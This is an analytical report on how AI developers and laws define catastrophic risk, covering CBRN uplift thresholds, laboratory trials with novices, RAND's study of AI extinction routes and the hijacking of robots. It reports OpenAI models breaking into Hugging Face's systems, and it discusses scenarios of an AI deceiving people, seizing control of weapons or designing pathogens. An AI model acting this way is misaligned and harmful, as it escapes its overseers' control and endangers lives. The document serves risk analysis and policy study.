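| Anthropic, novel weapons | Chemical, biological | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The model can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
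| OpenAI, High | Chemical, biological | A novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Chemical, biological | An expert, or no person at all | The model enables a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
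| Google DeepMind, CBRN | All four | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | No launch without mitigations |

Two of the three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from their thresholds. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, and *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, covered all four types of weapon. Anthropic's current thresholds do not mention the two types, and OpenAI has moved them to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI also uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. As a result, most of the evidence in the two companies' reports on "CBRN" risk is about biology.

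OpenAI explains its treatment of nuclear weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to comply with the new laws. Much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The scarcity of materials is a good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, but the secrecy only makes it hard for OpenAI to tell how worried to be.

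Both companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they compared each model with the previous one instead, every model might add only a little, and a developer could release models for years without ever finding significant uplift. At a later stage, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, but then its board and its governing trust must both approve the report.

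Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" can be read in very different ways. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, which is a large difference if millions of people have access to the model. Experiments with novices can measure how much a given model helps, but they can't establish which percentage OpenAI meant.

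Google DeepMind says it has not reached its threshold. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate mitigations. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this addition but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

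### How Anthropic applied its thresholds in 2026

Anthropic internally calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. This judgment had limited effect because Anthropic had already been using ASL-3 protections since May 2025, when it could not rule out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, needed them.

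The decision about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was harder. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because CB-2 is about replacing the one scientist whose judgement a project depends on. A model can save a well-funded team months of reading and troubleshooting without being able to replace that scientist.

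But Anthropic had introduced the wording about world-leading specialists only on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before the report on Mythos 5. It called the change a clarification that better matched the threat it was worried about. In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026). By early 2026 it was describing CB-2 in terms of help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

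There is a decent case for the new wording. Almost any good scientific assistant helps a team of experts to some extent, so a threshold based on help alone would include many models that add little danger, and a shortage of top specialists may be what has prevented novel weapons. Still, "can significantly help well-resourced attackers" sounds much like the condition Anthropic had just replaced. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic itself wrote, revised and ran the test and interpreted the result.

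The practical difference would have been modest in any case. For a model beyond CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to share its findings about the most likely threats with policymakers. It recommends that the industry do more, including making security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model. Anthropic says this is one of the measures it cannot promise to take alone.

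### What the laws count as a catastrophe

President Biden's executive order listed CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples of serious risks. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Since the order was revoked, the main American laws on the subject have come from the states.

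California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to the Californian law. The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Text | How much harm | By what route |
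|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | No figure | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or evasion of human control |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control |
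| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | A CBRN weapon, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |
| EU code of practice | No figure | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control or harmful manipulation |

New York's figure of 100 is probably out of date because of the amendments, though many summaries still give it. California's figure was still current in May 2026, when OpenAI used it in its compliance document. OpenAI's version mentions only "fatalities", whereas the statute also counts serious injuries. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, so it would fall well short under OpenAI's version, but it injured thousands and might well qualify under the statute. The anthrax letters and the Goiânia accident would not qualify on casualties under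 either.

California's law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk above the harm done by most real CBRN attacks, apart from nuclear ones, but far below what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. OpenAI's policy defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which is at least forty times the casualties and two hundred times the money in California's law. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a still higher benchmark of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A developer could truthfully say that its model posed no "severe" risk by its own standards even if the model met California's definition of catastrophic risk.

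The number is also only half of the test in California's SB 53, because the harm must come by one of the listed routes. If an AI system led doctors to give thousands of patients the wrong drug, that alone would not meet the definition, however many died. A developer whose model meets the definition does not necessarily have to withhold it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and report serious incidents. The EU code also requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, but it sets no number of deaths that would make a risk unacceptable.

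### Why these weapons, and what the choice leaves out

The easiest argument for measuring AI against CBRN weapons is that people already agree these weapons are a serious danger. States have treated them as a special category since 1948 and have signed treaties against most of them, so companies and legislators do not have to persuade anyone that a new pandemic would be a serious harm. "Everyone agrees we can't get this wrong," King told Axios about AI's biological abilities. It would be hard to say the same about political persuasion or job losses. Governments have also spent decades studying how people make these weapons and how to stop them, so there are experts to consult.

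The weapons also give testers something definite to look for. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compared six kinds of AI catastrophe and described the CBRN kind as intentional, linear and direct: a malicious person uses a capable model, releases an agent, and people die. Each step suggests a question that a developer can ask before release. (Chin also describes the effects as mostly confined to those involved in the activity, which is a strange thing to say about a pathogen.)

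Developers test for CBRN risk indirectly, because testing directly whether a model can help make a weapon would mean making one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the tests that OpenAI used in November 2026. One measured how well the model predicted the results of unpublished experiments, and another had it plan laboratory work in simulation with harmless organisms. These tests measure scientific skill, from which OpenAI has to infer how dangerous the model is. OpenAI says that failing some of its evaluations can rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached that level. Models used to fail these evaluations but now often pass, so a developer has to rely on expert judgement or assume, as OpenAI sometimes has, that the model has reached the dangerous level.

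Severity is also somewhat less settled than it looks. OpenAI's example of a Critical biological threat is one comparable to a new "Class A" agent, a reference to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list of the most dangerous agents. OpenAI says such a threat could kill millions. Anthrax is on that list, but the anthrax letters killed five people. An agent's death toll depends on how it spreads and how someone releases it, as well as on its category.

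Critics' more basic objection is that the measure favours harms that are easy to name and test. OpenAI more or less concedes the point about testing, since it closely tracks a risk only if the risk is "measurable" as well as plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its 2023 policy tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version does not, because OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

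The subject has since returned because the EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. OpenAI therefore has to address it in its compliance document, where the company says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which suggests that companies disagree about what can be measured.

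The critic of OpenAI's thresholds for novices also suggests that biological and cyber misuse may be relatively low-stakes when a company controls access to its model, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened and the company could withdraw the model. This seems right for many kinds of crime. It is less reassuring for contagious pathogens, because the first successful attack might be a large one, and it does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

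Developers reply that CBRN weapons are only one of the things they test for, and the events of 2026 largely support them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level, and it did so because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The incident that most changed OpenAI's practices that year also had nothing to do with weapons. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, OpenAI had paused some of its training and was rewriting its safety policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, though the company said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access.

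The reply works less well for Anthropic on cyberattacks, since its policy has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research but none specifically for hacking. It works better on AI research, because Anthropic's firmest promises depend on that threshold. Anthropic would consider it crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons plausibly connected with automation. But Anthropic revised this wording in both April and July 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

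All these thresholds, for weapons or other harms, are meant for a developer examining its own models. Chin's other catastrophes include people gradually losing control as they hand over more decisions to AI, and AI making rivalry between states more dangerous. Critics also complain that the focus on misuse by outsiders overlooks military uses. Such harm could come from many models and many reasonable-looking decisions over several years, and a developer could test every model before release without finding anything wrong.

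## AI as a route to CBRN weapons

Company thresholds and state laws are both based on the assumption that an AI model could help someone kill many people with a CBRN weapon. How far this is true depends on how much of the work is acquiring knowledge. An attacker has to want to carry out an attack, learn how, get the materials, make the weapon and deliver it.

### From intent to delivery

Information helps with some of these steps much more than with others.

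| Step | What information can ease | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Doubts about whether an attack is feasible | A wish to kill |
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining published science; design work on a computer | Secrets, and skill that comes only with practice |
| Materials | Working out what a project needs | The materials, which suppliers and governments can withhold |
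| Production | Planning, and working out why something failed | Equipment, premises, steady hands and many attempts |
| Delivery | Planning | A working device, and control over the agent outside the laboratory |

Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists on each stage of weapons development. They reasoned that because AI runs on data, a model can directly affect a step only if somebody has automated it or turned it into data, as biotech companies have done with the genomes of pathogens. They summed up the outlook for nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility", meaning that AI may save time for a state that already has a programme but does not supply the fissile material that a group would need to build a bomb. They also pointed to machines such as gene synthesisers and 3D printers, which turn files into objects and so let software affect the physical steps.

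Knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a dirty bomb, so AI can do little to help someone build one. Biological weapons cause the most concern, partly because much of modern biology already exists as data and partly because organisms multiply, so an attacker can start with a very small amount.

Intent is the step that people discuss least, but there is now some evidence about it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several scientists that year from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Some of the requests apparently came from state laboratories, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis. These users were trained scientists, whereas most experiments on uplift have studied beginners.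 Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI system acting on its own has started a weapons project, bought biological materials or released a pathogen.

An attacker has to complete every step, which limits how much help with one step can raise the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a determined group has a 10% chance of completing each of the four steps after intent. Its chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI guaranteed success at the knowledge step, that chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, and more help with knowledge could not raise it further. In general, removing a step that the group has a chance *p* of completing multiplies its overall chance of success by 1/*p*.

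This is less reassuring than it looks because a good AI assistant may help with production as well as knowledge. If it doubles the chance of success at each step, it quadruples the overall chance. More people may also try if the project looks easier.

The same arithmetic helps defenders, who can add obstacles at any step. RAND, an American research organisation, advises that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND recommends restricting access to AI tools, screening orders for ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. The US government tightened control over materials in 2026 with new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, as Homeland Security Newswire noted that November.

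### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AI already helps beginners a lot with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of such problems. Those who could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which Zhang had expert scores. LLMs working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

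Anthropic found something similar when it gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to Último Segundo, participants who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet. But writing a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out, and in an earlier Anthropic experiment on basic laboratory procedures, in 2024, Claude made no detectable difference.

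*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether the advantage holds in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had been brief. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

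The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a type of virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

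Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

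The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with an LLM, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The pooled figure is higher than 0.79 because it draws on much more than the nine people who finished the core sequence. For example, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because they chose the pooled analysis after the fact, it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none. A fivefold benefit from these LLMs on a typical task seems very unlikely.

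Five people in the group without LLMs, who had hardly any laboratory experience, completed all three core tasks in two months using little more than search engines and YouTube. However, the researchers had given them a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. The trial did not test whether anyone could find the laboratory and supplies and then join the tasks together, as a real attacker would have to.

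### Later models and more skilled people

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. How much this matters depends on why they failed to help. One explanation is that the work requires "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

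But the models also frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, for example, whereas a 2026 model got both right. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models should help more, but only another laboratory trial can measure what beginners would do with the better advice. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

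Other scientists at SecureBio think people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the group without LLMs grew the cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few people in either group finished the harder tasks, which is evidence against it.

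The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40%, but the actual figure was 5%. Before learning this, the forecasters estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards, they lowered their estimate to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the study in 2026 found that LLMs raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

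Even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the forecasters' estimate of the danger. This would make sense if beginners account for a small part of the danger or if the other steps remain hard. The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Most had overestimated the models of 2025, so they may have overcorrected.

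Trained biologists may also be more important to study than beginners. There are many beginners, but each has a lot to learn, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two things that a model can supply, and is better at spotting its mistakes. When Anthropic had PhD-level biologists plan for catastrophic biological scenarios in 2026, those with access to its models averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though the reviewers did not judge any plan fully workable. This test was also done on paper, and nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory, although they are probably the first people for whom a little help would make a dangerous difference.

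The results of the 2025 trial do not apply to the specialised AI models that biologists use, which are trained on genetic and protein data and can produce designs not found in nature. In 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI-written genomes had yielded 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. Such models used to require expertise to run. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how LLM agents can increasingly operate some of them without a person's help, which opens them to more people and lets experts test many more designs. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford quoted by Enikos, still considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but thinks specialised models could change that.

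### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

All of this concerns people who use AI as an assistant. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) studied a more extreme possibility, in which an AI tries to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started out sceptical about AI risk and tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to kill people, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

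They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They considered three ways AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons: a government might put AI into the chain of decisions, an AI might deceive the people in that chain, or it might take control without permission. They concluded that some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Humans are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

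Pathogens worried them more. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. If *N* is the world's population, *r* the share of people whom the disease reaches and *f* the share of those who die,

survivors = *N* × (1 − *r* × *f*).

If a disease infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, 820,000 would survive. The death rate would have to exceed 99.99994% to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of the world would leave 82 million survivors. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected. The AI would have more difficulty with communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, because it would have to find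 them and kill them some other way. The team could not say that extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out.

The headcount leaves out the conditions survivors would face. If the deaths fell evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors, with no working hospitals or power stations and possibly no idea where anybody else was. Vermeer believes a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but presumably they would have to be within reach of one another. The RAND team, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, shared ÓhÉigeartaigh's concern that the survivors of one disaster could succumb to the next. The team added that an attacker might combine methods, and that a pathogen would not have to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres.

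The climate scenario came closest to refuting their hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to run chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

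From the three cases Vermeer's team drew up a list of what an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice its plan
- the ability to keep going once there was nobody left to maintain it

They concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The last is especially hard for an AI that depends on human technicians, because a successful pandemic would probably shut down the power supply and the data centres before the AI had finished, unless it had capable robots. Vermeer nonetheless thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

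He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the dangerous gases, improving pandemic monitoring and funding AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing for other reasons. He opposes shutting down AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the study, which estimated neither the benefits nor the probability of catastrophe.

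### What the critics and RAND have each shown

Critics replied that the study tested only routes that people already know about. They argued that an AI far more intelligent than its opponents might find others, and that three people listing the options they can think of cannot reliably predict what it would do. This objection is fair if the three scenarios are treated as a complete list. It is also very hard to answer, because no study can examine a method that nobody has thought of, though critics have no evidence for such methods either. The objection applies less to RAND's list of capabilities than to its scenarios, because almost any method would require some way of acting on the physical world.

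They also objected that RAND was wrong to look for a direct way to kill everyone, because conquerors rarely work that way. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever came next, and could make people do much of the work. On this view, researchers should estimate how hard it would be for an AI to take control, not how many people would survive.

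This is the better of the two objections, because people who have lost control of their food, weapons and communications cannot isolate themselves and wait, the way the survivors in RAND's pandemic scenario do. But the example from 1940 leaves out that the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, after days of fighting in which many soldiers had died. The threat to bomb more cities was believable because the aircraft were there. An AI would need something equivalent, so it would still have to meet RAND's requirements for control of physical systems and for human helpers. The critics have shown that taking control could be a much easier first step than killing everyone, but not that an AI could do it.

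RAND has shown that a very large number of deaths would still fall far short of extinction, and that extinction by the methods it studied would almost certainly take sustained, deliberate effort. Vermeer himself describes the nuclear outcome as cataclysmic, though the study's conclusion about it is easy to misread as reassurance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who talk about the odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. RAND's study addresses extinction and offers almost no evidence about the risk of collapse.

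Showing that one route is unlikely does not put a ceiling on the total risk. If *A*, *B* and *C* are different ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one of them is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, and no higher than the sum of all three. A high figure for a single route is therefore enough to show that the total is high. But if somebody shows that *A* has a chance of 0.01%, *B* or *C* could still be much more likely. To put a ceiling on the total, a researcher would need an upper limit for every route, including combinations, and some reason to think the list was complete.

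The same logic applies to the laboratory trial, which tested only beginners, using one generation of models, on part of the work for one kind of weapon. A larger trial could have ruled out a big effect for those beginners, but we would have learned little from it about experts, specialised biological models or an AI acting alone. The routes also overlap, so we can't simply add their probabilities. Chin treats the misuse of CBRN weapons and a sudden loss of control as separate kinds of catastrophe, but in his example of a sudden loss of control, the AI kills people by creating biological weapons and building drones.

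## Robots as a route to physical harm

Capable robots would help an AI control physical systems and keep operating without human technicians, which are two of the four requirements in RAND's extinction study. Robots also raise concerns about smaller-scale harm, since a hijacked robot could injure someone long before any AI could manage without people.

### How software acts on the physical world

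A program by itself only changes data. To injure anyone, it needs people who will act for it, infrastructure connected to a network, or machines that move.

| Means | Scale | Speed | How people can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | As many as the software can pay, persuade or deceive | Hours to years | Any of them can refuse or warn others |
| Connected infrastructure, such as power and water | One system may serve millions | Seconds for a blackout, longer where backups hold out | Operators can disconnect it, but may lose the service as well |
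| Robots and vehicles | As many machines as the attacker can reach | Seconds, if the machines are already near people | Somebody can cut the power or wait for the batteries to run down |

People are by far the most versatile of the three routes to physical harm, but the Tokyo subway attack needed five cult members willing to board the trains, and any of them could have gone to the police. Infrastructure is already in place, so an attacker doesn't need a robot to cause a blackout. Robots would add most where a task requires hands or movement and no one is willing to do it. An attacker could also combine these routes, for instance by using vehicles to damage infrastructure.

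### One software update away

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It counts self-driving cars and drones as robots, along with household and business machines. In its worst case, a hostile state or an AI that nobody controls finds a weakness common to many robots and sends them malicious instructions. The robots carry these out intelligently, so the attacker doesn't have to steer each one. The paper assumes AGI, in the weaker sense of AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and accepts that experts disagree about when that will arrive.

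The paper sorts the possible effects by attacker. Individuals might use hijacked robots to stalk people, commit occasional assaults or, at worst, cause one mass-casualty event. The paper lists no effects for them under "catastrophic damage". Organised groups might run a terror campaign or cause several mass-casualty events. Hostile states could go as far as an insurgency or general warfare.

That blank is a little odd, because if one flaw gives access to a million machines and an AI does the hard work, it isn't obvious why the attacker has to be a state. The same paper describes hypothetical AI agents that hijack robots for hire, which a lone criminal could presumably afford. The RAND team may think that only a state could find such a flaw and keep it secret for long enough, but they don't explain the blank.

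The paper's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots, vehicles and drones strike fuel storage while other vehicles delay the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping capacity. The paper gives no estimate of deaths, but it says that the attack would destroy public trust in robots, and that there might be too few trained people to repair the damage if robots had already taken over their jobs.

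The claim concerns only robots that somebody has turned against their owners. Vermeer and his co-authors exclude robots that a state builds for war, such as military drones. The claim holds only if enough capable robots are in use, they share a vulnerability, an AI can direct them, and defenders are too slow to stop it.

### Are there enough capable robots?

Robots are numerous enough to be a route to physical harm. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the most widely used counts. IFR (2026) put the number of industrial robots in operation at a record 5 million in 2025. The other figures in this table come from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) and cover only sales in 2025.

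| Kind of robot | Number | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 5 million in operation | Factory work |
| Consumer | Almost 34.2 million sold | Household tasks |
| Professional service | Almost 250,000 sold | Transport and logistics (117,500 of them), guiding visitors, cleaning |
| Full-size humanoid | About 7,000 sold | Pilot projects, research |

The report on service robots covers a sample of 238 suppliers and does not adjust for the rest of the industry, so the true numbers may be higher. Humanoids are especially hard to count. IFR's figure covers only those taller than 140 cm. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put the number at 16,000 for the same year, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives totals of 19,100 from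 one firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Makers also disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree thinks its rival Agibot should not count robots on wheels.

Whichever total is right, it is much smaller than the "millions" in RAND's warning. The RAND team worries most about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry a computer powerful enough to run an AGI model. The robots that exist in the millions are mostly factory arms and vacuum cleaners, which lack at least one of these abilities. Vermeer and his colleagues write that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot.

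Current humanoids aren't very capable either. IFR describes most of their uses as specialised and says they often need a remote operator. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were trying out single- or double-digit numbers of them per plant, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). In Counterpoint's breakdown for early 2026, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoids, data collection and research for 27%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Long, complicated tasks remain one of their weakest points. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists human-level dexterity and productivity among the things humanoids must still achieve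 to fill gaps in the workforce.

Self-driving cars are the most important exception, because a car can kill someone without being able to handle objects. They make the premise more plausible for crashes and blocked roads than for the general-purpose robot army that the word "insurgency" suggests.

The shortage of humanoids may not last. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 to ship in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The Business Times cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. This premise is false now, but it could become true within a few years if these forecasts are roughly right and the robots also become more skilful.

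### One flaw in many machines

The evidence for a shared vulnerability is better. Two companies, Agibot and Unitree, supply about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, and Chinese makers supplied more than 97% in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A serious flaw in one company's software could therefore affect a large share of the world's humanoids. Robots from different makers may also share software. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies, points to the widespread use of Linux, a standard set of robot programs called ROS, and wireless updates.

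Researchers have found weaknesses in commercial robots. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examines the Unitree G1, which El Diario Web calls the most widely shipped humanoid. Its makers had built in serious protections, including two layers of encryption, but the researchers also found critical flaws that could let an attacker steal data or use the robot to attack other systems. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes a study that found ten weaknesses in the wireless links, software, cloud services and hardware of a four-legged Unitree robot. Training the robot's language model to refuse harmful requests would not fix most of them.

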